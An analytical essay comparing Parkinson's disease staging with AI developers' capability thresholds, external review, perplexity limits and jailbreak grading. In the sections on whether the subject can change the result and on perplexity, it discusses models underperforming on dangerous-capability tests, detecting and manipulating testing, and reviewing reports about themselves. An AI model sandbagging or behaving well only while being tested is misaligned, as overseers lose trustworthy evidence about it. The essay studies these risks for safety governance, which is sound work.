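Governments do sometimes attach consequences to a Hoehn and Yahr stage, though. In Japan, the state helps pay for a patient's care from Stage 3 onwards if the patient also needs some help in daily life, according to *Effects of physician visit frequency for Parkinson's disease treatment on mortality*. The scheme covered 127,536 people in March 2018. In Taiwan, only patients at Stages 3 to 5 of the modified scale may apply for disability certification and its benefits, as *Dementia-Related Functional Disability in Moderate to Advanced Parkinson's Disease* explains.

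These rules show that the difference lies in how people use a scale, and why a descriptive scale can make a poor trigger. The carpenter in the earlier example needs his wife to dress him, but he is at Stage 1 and wouldn't qualify in either country. The shop manager is at Stage 3 and could apply in Taiwan, even though he works full time and lives alone. Japan's extra condition would exclude him.

### Levels written before the cases

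Hoehn and Yahr based their five stages on patients they had already seen. OpenAI had defined its Critical level for cybersecurity by April 2025, but no model received that rating until September 2026, so for more than sixteen months the level described something nobody had observed.

A developer's capability tests are harder to check than a neurologist's tests. A neurologist can try a balance test on people who have already fallen and count how many of them it misses. A developer has no model that is known to have helped a novice build a weapon, so it can't measure how often its biology tests would miss a dangerous model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) acknowledges that the company "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about which tests will decide whether a model has passed a threshold.

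Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies, led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its own policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) says it was a mistake to imagine a single "risk line". The line would have had to come early enough to prevent serious risk, yet late enough for the evidence to persuade governments. Anthropic instead entered a zone of ambiguity, and was still there more than nine months after activating its stronger biology safeguards.

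Developers can reply that they have to define a level before any model reaches it, because the level triggers safeguards. If they waited to study several Critical models first, the safeguards would come after the danger. They also anchor the levels to people whose abilities are familiar, such as novices and mid-career engineers, even when no model can yet match them.

Hoehn and Yahr based their stages on patients they had observed, but within a few years of their paper, levodopa had produced patients unlike any in their study, including people who, like the accountant, move between Stages 2 and 4 in a single morning. The difference between observed stages and predicted thresholds is therefore one of degree, and it shrinks as models reach the higher levels. For example, OpenAI can now compare a new model with Astra instead of relying only on a written description of Critical.

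### One push or two groups of people

A doctor can test a patient's balance in a few seconds, but a developer measuring uplift has to compare people who have a model's help with people who don't. In the invented trial described earlier, 3 of 20 novices succeeded alone and 6 of 20 succeeded with a model. A trial would need about 120 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level.

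Some thresholds are even harder to test. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons concerns well-funded teams, and its example is a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs. No one could recruit dozens of such teams and assign half of them to work without the model. The baseline is also a world with only the AI models of 2023. Researchers can keep newer models away from volunteers during a trial, but they can't remove what the volunteers have already learned from them.

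The bedside test is weaker evidence than it looks. *Early Postural Instability in Parkinson's Disease* describes the pull test, in which the examiner tugs the patient backwards by the shoulders, as the main clinical test of balance. *Presence and origin of variability of the pull test and push-and-release test* reports that, in data from three clinical trials, more than half of the patients who had developed postural instability tested normal again at a later visit. Parkinson's disease gets worse over time, so many of those results were probably wrong, although treatment or the time of the last tablet could explain some of them.

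Poor technique is one likely cause. *The Choice of Leg During Pull Test in Parkinson's Disease* cites a study of 66 trial patients in which examiners pulled 77% of them too lightly and gave 36% too little room to recover. *Precision Balance Assessment in Parkinson’s Disease* describes agreement on the test as low, both between raters and when the same rater repeats it. This suggests that the earlier study, in which two specialists at one centre agreed almost perfectly, may not be typical.

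If the examiner pulls too lightly during the pull test, an unsteady patient can look steady and stay at Stage 2. A developer makes the same kind of error when it tests a model with poor prompts or too few tools, which can make the model look less capable than it is.

Mistakes are easier to find in neurology than in AI safety. Neurologists discovered the reversals because the pull test is quick enough to repeat at every visit. A developer that spends months on an uplift trial gets one result, and may never learn whether a second trial would have given the same result.

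### Can the subject change the result?

A patient in a balance test and an AI model in a capability test can both perform below their real ability, but neither can easily fake a good performance. In the balance test, good performance is the reassuring result. In a test for dangerous capabilities, the reassuring result is a low score, which a model may produce even if it has the capability. A reassuring result is therefore less trustworthy for a model than for a patient.

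The concern is greater if a model can tell when someone is testing it. In July 2026, Anthropic wrote that it couldn't guarantee it would keep meeting its safety standard for sabotage, partly because AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". A model that recognises a test might follow the rules only while the test lasts, so the concern is about how the model behaves as well as how capable it is.

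In an invented example, a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has crossed a capability threshold, and it adds safeguards if the chance is above 5%. On its test, 90% of models below the threshold score low. If models always did their best, only 10% of those above the threshold would score low, and a low score would reduce the estimated chance to about 4.5%. If some models underperformed, that 10% might be 50%, and a low score would reduce the chance only to about 19%, so the developer would still need to add safeguards.

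| | Chance of a crossing after a low score | After a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Models always do their best | 4.5% | 79% |
| Some underperform | 19% | 68% |

A high score calls for safeguards in both rows, but the same low score clears the model only in the first.

However, a model may get a high score from memory if it was trained on the test questions. Anthropic's August risk report included a review of the report by one of the company's own models, Mythos 5. The review noted that some test material had leaked into training data, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

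Patients can affect their results too. They may brace themselves when they know a pull is coming, and a patient in Taiwan has a financial reason to seem unsteady. In *The Choice of Leg*, each person received three pulls, and a few used a different leg for one of them. In half of these cases it was the third pull, perhaps because the person was tired or had learned what to expect. But a neurologist can usually compare the test with how the patient walks into the room or with what the family reports. Developers can look for similar evidence in records of ordinary use, but they hope those records contain no evidence of the most dangerous abilities.

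Mythos 5's review also creates a problem that neurology doesn't have, since patients don't help to write their doctors' assessments. The model had access to internal messages, documents and code, and wrote the review in 24 minutes. It noted its conflict of interest and judged the report largely faithful, but found one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them. The review was useful, but as developers rely more on models for this kind of work, an unreliable model could distort the evidence about itself. Anthropic's policy recommends very high standards of evidence for that situation.

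### Who pays for a high rating?

A neurologist usually loses nothing by writing Stage 3 instead of Stage 2, but a developer that gives its own model a high rating may have to delay a product, restrict its customers or spend more on security.

Suppose again that a false alarm causes a loss of 1 and a miss causes a loss of 19. The developer bears the whole loss from a false alarm, but only 1 of the 19 if it misses a dangerous model, because other people suffer most of the harm. The cut-off formula then gives 5% for society and 50% for a developer that counts only its own losses.

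Stricter consequences can make the problem worse. Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have required the company to pause. If a pause raises the penalty for a false alarm from 1 to 19, even a developer that cares fully about harm to others will wait until there is a 50% chance that the model has crossed the threshold. Karnofsky describes feeling "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgements as a result, but he gives this pressure as a reason for rewriting the policy. GovAI accepts that the incentive was real and thinks it better to be honest about constraints than to retain promises that a company won't keep. However, a more honest rating now leads to less action than it would have under the old policy.

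External review is the obvious remedy, and it has already changed what one developer did. After METR reviewed an early Anthropic report on sabotage, the company said that one weakness "became clear only in response to questions from METR" and that the work had sped up some changes, according to *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) says that, for this later review, METR saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages that the company had removed from the public version, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. In February and March 2026, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside their companies, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

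Anthropic's rules for reviewers are fairly strict. A reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in the company, and the people involved can't have close personal relationships with anyone who works there. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has to approve the choice.

A review becomes compulsory only after Anthropic itself rates a model above the automated-research threshold, so a company that wrongly rates its model below the threshold avoids the compulsory review that might have caught the mistake. The trust can also ask for a review at any time, but it hadn't done so when the August report came out.

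Reviewers can also miss whatever the developer has overlooked. For eleven months, Anthropic's biology filters didn't run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges. The company found no clearly concerning misuse. But it hadn't considered these platforms in its February risk report, so an outsider who checked the report's reasoning could easily have approved it.

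Another difficulty is that many assessors are small and can come to depend financially on the companies they assess, as Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* points out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that even the best outside assessments of AI lack features standard in older industries, such as independent auditors who draw extensively on non-public information. METR's reviews partly meet this standard, but they depend on the developer's cooperation.

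New York's RAISE Act still leaves outside assessment almost entirely to developers, according to *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*. California lets companies design their own safety practices while the government checks their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) supports that approach but concludes that the state needs a stronger system for evaluation and assessment.

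One argument for self-assessment is that developers know their models best and sometimes publish conclusions that hurt their own interests. Anthropic raised its February estimate of its models' risk from "very low" to "low" after discovering a gap in its filters. This is good evidence that the company doesn't always choose the convenient answer. But outsiders see only the corrections a company decides to publish, so they can't tell how often it leaves a convenient mistake uncorrected.

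### Does a new wording correct the line or move it?

The definitions of the original Hoehn and Yahr stages have not changed since 1967, although many researchers now use the version with half-points. Anthropic, by contrast, published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026 alone, and four of them changed or clarified the wording of a threshold.

| 2026 | Change to the threshold | Reason Anthropic gave |
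|---|---|---|
| February | Dropped the level for automating an entry-level researcher's work, leaving only the one for a dramatic acceleration | Part of a complete rewrite |
| April | Specified that overall AI progress must double, not researchers' productivity | Readers had found the wording unclear |
| May | For new weapons, replaced "significantly help" with "functionally substitute" for scarce experts | To match the threat more closely |
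| July | Excluded cases where AI only offsets a slowdown elsewhere | To mark the start of rapid self-improvement |

All four changes made a threshold harder to reach, or ruled out a reading that would have been easier to meet. The timing of the first also looks bad. On 10 February, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the entry-level threshold, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold and the commitment to write a formal case for safety once a model crossed it.

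The May change affected an actual judgement. According to The Next Web, Anthropic reported in August that its models might give significant uplift to the people the threshold is concerned with but didn't meet the new wording. Under the old wording, whether they met the threshold would at least have been in doubt.

Four changes are too few to prove a motive, and other changes went in the opposite direction. The February rewrite added the threshold for sabotage, and the current research threshold is easier to meet in one respect because it counts an expected doubling. The May change probably reduced protection only slightly in practice, because the safeguards for known weapons stayed in place.

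Karnofsky defends the revisions by arguing that people should judge each one on its merits. He always regarded the first policy as a draft, and he argues that a rigid promise about a fast-changing technology can force a company to spend its effort on the wrong safeguards. His argument has some merit, since keeping Anthropic's original threshold for self-copying models would have helped nobody. Stability has also had drawbacks in neurology, where the Hoehn and Yahr stages still leave out depression.

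The charge that Anthropic moved the threshold is stronger where a model was already close to it. When a company rewrites a threshold that its current model may have reached, it knows which model will benefit, which it can't know when correcting a distant threshold. It therefore needs a better reason than a general right to revise. By this standard, the February and May changes deserve more suspicion than the 2024 decision to downgrade the self-copying threshold. Anthropic did let readers of the August report check the May change by disclosing the possible uplift as well as the new conclusion.

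Frequent rewording also makes it harder to follow a trend. A neurologist can compare her patients with those in the 1967 paper because Stage 3 still means the same thing. Comparing Anthropic's yearly judgements can't show how much closer AI has come to automating research since 2024, because the company answered a different question each time.

Another difficulty is that developers release new models before long studies of the old ones end. Patients change much more slowly, so a neurologist can still learn from a study that took ten years. But researchers could reuse part of an uplift study. If 15% of novices complete a laboratory task without AI, that figure still applies when a developer releases a new model, so researchers could test only a new group with the new model's help. The comparison would be weaker than one from a fresh trial because the two groups might differ in other ways,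 but it would need only half as many new volunteers.

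## Would finer or continuous measures do better for AI?

Neurologists who found five stages too crude added half-points, scored each symptom separately and later staged the underlying biology. AI developers and their critics have proposed similar changes to capability levels. Some want more levels or a continuous score, while others want a written argument or a government-controlled scale. Each proposal fixes a fault, but somebody still has to decide at what point to act.

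### An extra level

The closest AI equivalent of Stage 2.5 is Anthropic's March 2025 split of its AI research threshold into two levels. A model would reach the lower level if it could fully automate entry-level research work, and the upper level if it could dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic specified safeguards for each level, so it could strengthen protections in two steps instead of one.

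Each extra level adds a line that assessors can disagree about. Suppose models' true abilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and assessors can't agree about any model within 5 points of a line. Then 10% of models are in dispute with one line, 20% with two, and 40% with four. Each mistake does less harm, though, because a model placed one level too low misses only one step of the safeguards. Extra levels therefore suit safeguards that a developer can add gradually, but help less with a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to release a model.

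Anthropic announced the new level without reporting any trial of it, and researchers had likewise begun using Stage 2.5 before anyone tested it. No model was close to replacing a junior researcher at the time, so real models would have made poor test cases. But two teams could have rated written descriptions of a dozen imaginary models, some deliberately borderline, and compared their ratings.

The level proved hard to apply, and by the time Anthropic dropped it in February 2026, ruling it out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". The two levels also measured different things, since the lower concerned whose work AI could replace and the upper concerned how fast the field was moving. A company whose senior researchers work much faster with AI, but who still need junior colleagues, could reach the upper level without reaching the lower.

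Anthropic had already avoided this difficulty when it launched Claude Opus 4.5, by promising a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This rule compares a new model with an existing one, much as geologists rank two minerals by which scratches the other. Nobody has to define a junior researcher's job to apply it, but it doesn't measure how dangerous Opus 4.5 itself was.

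### Time horizons and capability indices

A continuous score can show differences within a level, such as the gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are both rated High in cybersecurity. Two of the best-known such scores are METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI.

To find a model's time horizon, METR gives it tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. Models tend to succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, so METR fits a curve that we can write as

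*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

*P* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and *b* controls how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon, *h*, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A hypothetical model with a horizon of 16 hours and a *b* of 1 would succeed at 80% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks. The horizon is not the time the model spends working, nor is it a task length the model can reliably finish. A 50% success rate may be enough for a hacker who can keep trying, but not for someone who has only one chance.

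Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, to be "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. Above that limit, the time horizon has the same weakness as OpenAI's Critical level. METR couldn't distinguish a 40-hour horizon from a 400-hour one without creating longer tasks and finding out how long people take to do them.

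Hours form a ratio scale, but a model with a 16-hour horizon isn't necessarily twice as capable as one with an 8-hour horizon. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* takes the logarithm of the horizon, so every doubling counts as an equal step. This makes trends easier to draw, but it doesn't prove that going from one hour to two takes as much extra ability as going from eight to sixteen. A 2025 essay, *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence*, adds that METR's longer tasks also demand more specialised knowledge. A longer horizon may therefore reflect better coding or more knowledge of machine learning rather than an ability to handle long tasks.

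The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests using item response theory, a method also used for school exams. It estimates the difficulty of every test and the capability of every model together, and a model's expected score on a test depends on the gap between the two. Models therefore don't all have to take the same tests, and Anthropic's version of the index can include the company's internal tests, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

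Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the gaps unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary, as it is in Celsius. The size of the unit is arbitrary too. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* puts the average yearly gain among leading models at about 0.6 units, while Epoch's trend on its newer scale is 16.6 points a year.

The index also has a margin of error. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, at 154, with an interval of 151.5 to 158.4. At 16.6 points a year, that interval covers about five months of progress.

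A critical essay, *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, compares the index to IQ. An IQ rise from 115 to 130 may not be the same increase in intelligence as one from 85 to 100, because the spacing depends on the scale builders' assumptions. Anyone who rejects those assumptions can treat the index only as a ranking, even though its scores have decimals.

Epoch AI found that progress sped up in 2024 on both measures, by 90% on its index and by 40% on METR's time horizon. According to the essay, this agreement may not confirm the result, because people design tests with current models in mind and both measures could share the same distortion. Researchers had a similar problem interpreting the agreement between new Parkinson's scales and the Hoehn and Yahr scale.

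Both scores also combine many abilities into one number. A model could gain ten points on Epoch's index by getting better at mathematics while its ability to help with a biological weapon stayed the same. General scores are more useful for judging the pace of AI progress than for deciding which safeguards a particular model needs.

### OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers compare models by their perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and requires no test questions. Developers calculate it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next fragment of text.

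Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss. A lower loss means better predictions. To calculate it, they take the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each fragment that actually came next, then average the results. If those probabilities were 1/2 and 1/4, the loss is (0.69 + 1.39) / 2, or 1.04.

The loss of OpenAI's models was about 0.99 at GPT-3.5 and fell to about 0.76 by the time they began solving open mathematical problems, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is normal, the typical probability a model assigned to the correct next token rose from about 37% to about 47%.

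Perplexity is very reliable, because anyone who runs the same model on the same text in the same way will get the same number. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that it has also stayed useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete. It can show changes in pace too. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the way OpenAI measured its loss caused the change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested its models on only a small amount of text.

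Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a specific milestone.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The most serious is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, shows OpenAI models' losses alongside their scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index.

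| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

If developers had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.88, they would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, whose index score was 12 points higher. Loss put these two models in the wrong order, just as the Hoehn and Yahr scale ranked the disabled carpenter below the shop manager who works full time. Loss also barely changed across Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, although their index scores rose from 130 to 140.

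In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied 19 reasoning models with published weights to estimate how much progress a limit on perplexity would miss. Among models with equal perplexity, index scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), compared with 13.3 points for the best open models overall. A limit might therefore slow progress by about half at most. Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to the leading companies' closed models. Developers would also put more effort into reinforcement learning under a limit, so progress might slow by less than half.

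Kaplan thinks that this shift could itself be dangerous, because reinforcement learning may be a riskier way to make models more capable.

His remaining objection is that developers could manipulate the number. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It assigns Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite on any text that contains a Z, yet it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick, but might miss subtler ones, such as an unusual way of dividing text into fragments. A company could make its model look worse at predicting text than it is, much as a model can hide its ability by doing badly on a dangerous-capability test.

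Each company also measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast two companies' losses are falling but not the losses themselves. This is the easiest problem to fix. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could create a shared set of test text without much trouble.

Pachocki had acknowledged that perplexity misses progress outside pretraining, which is why he proposed using it with other measurements. Kaplan's objections are decisive against a limit on perplexity alone, but not against Pachocki's full proposal. Larsen and colleagues would support even a limit on perplexity alone, but would prefer one that also restricted new training methods, because companies could otherwise save up improvements and catch up quickly once the limit was lifted.

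### Where would the line go?

Even a perfectly accurate score doesn't trigger action until someone chooses a threshold. OpenAI, for example, hasn't said where the first limit would be or what evidence would show that people can monitor a model well enough, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

Choosing a value is harder for perplexity than for an ordinary capability threshold. Unlike "helps novices make a known weapon", a loss of 0.70 doesn't describe anything a person could do with the model. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph. To link a loss to a danger, developers would need the slow, ambiguous trials that a continuous score might seem to replace.

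Anthropic's threshold for automated research, a doubling of progress, is already a point on a continuous scale. METR's estimate of 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, left open whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, but it showed how close the decision was, which a report of "not met" would not have shown.

An interval also lets a developer use the cut-off formula directly. Suppose that, under the formula, a developer should add safeguards when there is more than a 5% chance that a model has crossed the line. If the developer can treat its 90% interval as a range of probable values, with a 5% chance that the true value is above the top, it should add safeguards when the top of the interval passes the line. For a line at 80, a score of 70 with an interval from 65 to 75 requires no new safeguards, but the same score with an interval from 55 to 85 does. A developer with poor evidence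 therefore has to be more careful, which gives it a reason to measure better, whereas a company that waits for proof of danger has a reason not to.

Some safeguards don't need a cut-off, because a developer can monitor more conversations or spend more on security as a model's score rises. But releasing a model's weights is all or nothing, so at least one decision will always need a cut-off.

### Grading jailbreaks on several scales

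Another option is to keep several ratings and combine them only at the end. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed this for jailbreaks, ways of getting a model past its safeguards. According to Ferreira (2026) in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the proposal grades a jailbreak by how much ability it unlocks, how widely it applies and how easy it is to use.

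Jailbreak grades cover how difficult a model's refusals are to get around, though only for the jailbreaks that somebody has found. Capability levels deliberately leave this difficulty out. OpenAI's rating of High, for example, describes a model with its refusals largely removed.

The Forum modelled its proposal on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security experts use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. Any such system needs a rule for combining its parts, and the choice of rule can change the result. In this invented example, each part has a score from 1 to 4.

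| | Ability unlocked | Scope | Ease of use | Sum | Product | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak A | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Jailbreak B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 2 |

A and B are equally severe by the sum, B is worse by the product, and A is worse by the highest score. Using the highest score doesn't require assuming that scores are evenly spaced, but it would give a top rating to a jailbreak that is very easy to use and unlocks nothing. Multiplying fits the idea that a jailbreak does little harm if any part is close to zero, but it treats a score of 4 as twice a score of 2, and a ranking doesn't establish that ratio.

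CVSS reduces this problem by recording the separate ratings in a short code that accompanies the overall score. A company that cares mostly about how easily attackers can exploit a flaw can then use those ratings to make its own ranking. For a similar reason, Goetz and colleagues advised researchers to report the four parts of the MDS-UPDRS separately.

### Written arguments instead of levels

Since February 2026, Anthropic has published Risk Reports that cover all its deployed models together. A capability level describes one model's ability, while a Risk Report can also include how people use the models, how well the safeguards work and what remains uncertain. A safety case is similar, but it is an argument that a particular system is safe enough. Google DeepMind requires one when a model reaches a Critical level, and OpenAI has guidelines for writing them.

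A written argument gives critics something specific to check. METR agreed with Anthropic's February conclusion about automated research but found the reasoning weak. It could not have assessed the reasoning if Anthropic had given only a rating of "not met".

The drawback is that these arguments are hard to compare. A regulator with twelve companies' reports would have to read all of them to learn whose models were most dangerous, and might still not know. Two companies could also describe the same evidence in very different tones. Larsen and colleagues consider perplexity harder to manipulate than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because perplexity is at least a definite number.

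Anthropic still uses ranked categories, summing up risks in its reports with words such as "very low" and "low". When it raised a rating from "very low" to "low" after finding a gap in its biology filters, anyone who saw only the two ratings might have concluded that the models had become more capable. The written explanation prevents that mistake, but most people will remember and repeat the short label. Hoehn gave the stage along with a description of the patient, and a risk report can similarly pair a clear rating with an explanation.

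Outsiders often can't see the evidence behind an argument, which makes it hard to judge how far to trust it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators who work inside AI companies. Anthropic, which Amodei leads, has begun working with such evaluators. These evaluators could check an argument against internal records, but this would do little to make different companies' reports comparable.

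### Hazard levels set by the government

A common public scale would make comparison much easier. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026), an unsigned policy document, proposes that US government agencies define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would develop the levels together. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would have six months to publish them.

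The proposal addresses two faults of the present system. Companies now use different definitions and baselines, so one company's "High" has no exact equivalent at another. They also rate their own models, even though a high rating can cost them money. Under the proposal, federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to their models and facilities, much as bank examiners do.

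The document is modeled on the government's nuclear hazard categories and biosafety levels. The Department of Energy assigns nuclear facilities to categories largely by how much radioactive material they contain, which an inspector can measure, and a laboratory can look up most familiar pathogens in a list. AI models have no comparable quantity or list, so the agencies would have to write anchors like the companies' own, and examiners would have the same trouble with borderline cases.

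The document also doesn't specify whether a model would get a separate level for each danger or one level overall. One overall level would be easier for the public to understand, but it would repeat the main fault of the Hoehn and Yahr scale, because people couldn't tell from a single number whether the danger came from hacking or biology.

Under the proposal, the agencies would test the levels against real incidents, which neither Hoehn and Yahr nor Anthropic did before using theirs. This could work well for cyberattacks, because AI agents have already broken into real systems. It would be much less informative about biological weapons, where the aim is to act before any incident happens. Past incidents also can't show whether two examiners would give the same model the same level. The agencies could find that out within six months by having separate teams rate the same difficult cases.

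Government levels would probably change less often than Anthropic's thresholds, which would make trends easier to follow but mistakes slower to correct. They would also apply only within one country. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published in September by China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, includes principles for grading AI risks. If each country develops its own scale, the official ratings of American and Chinese models might not be comparable.
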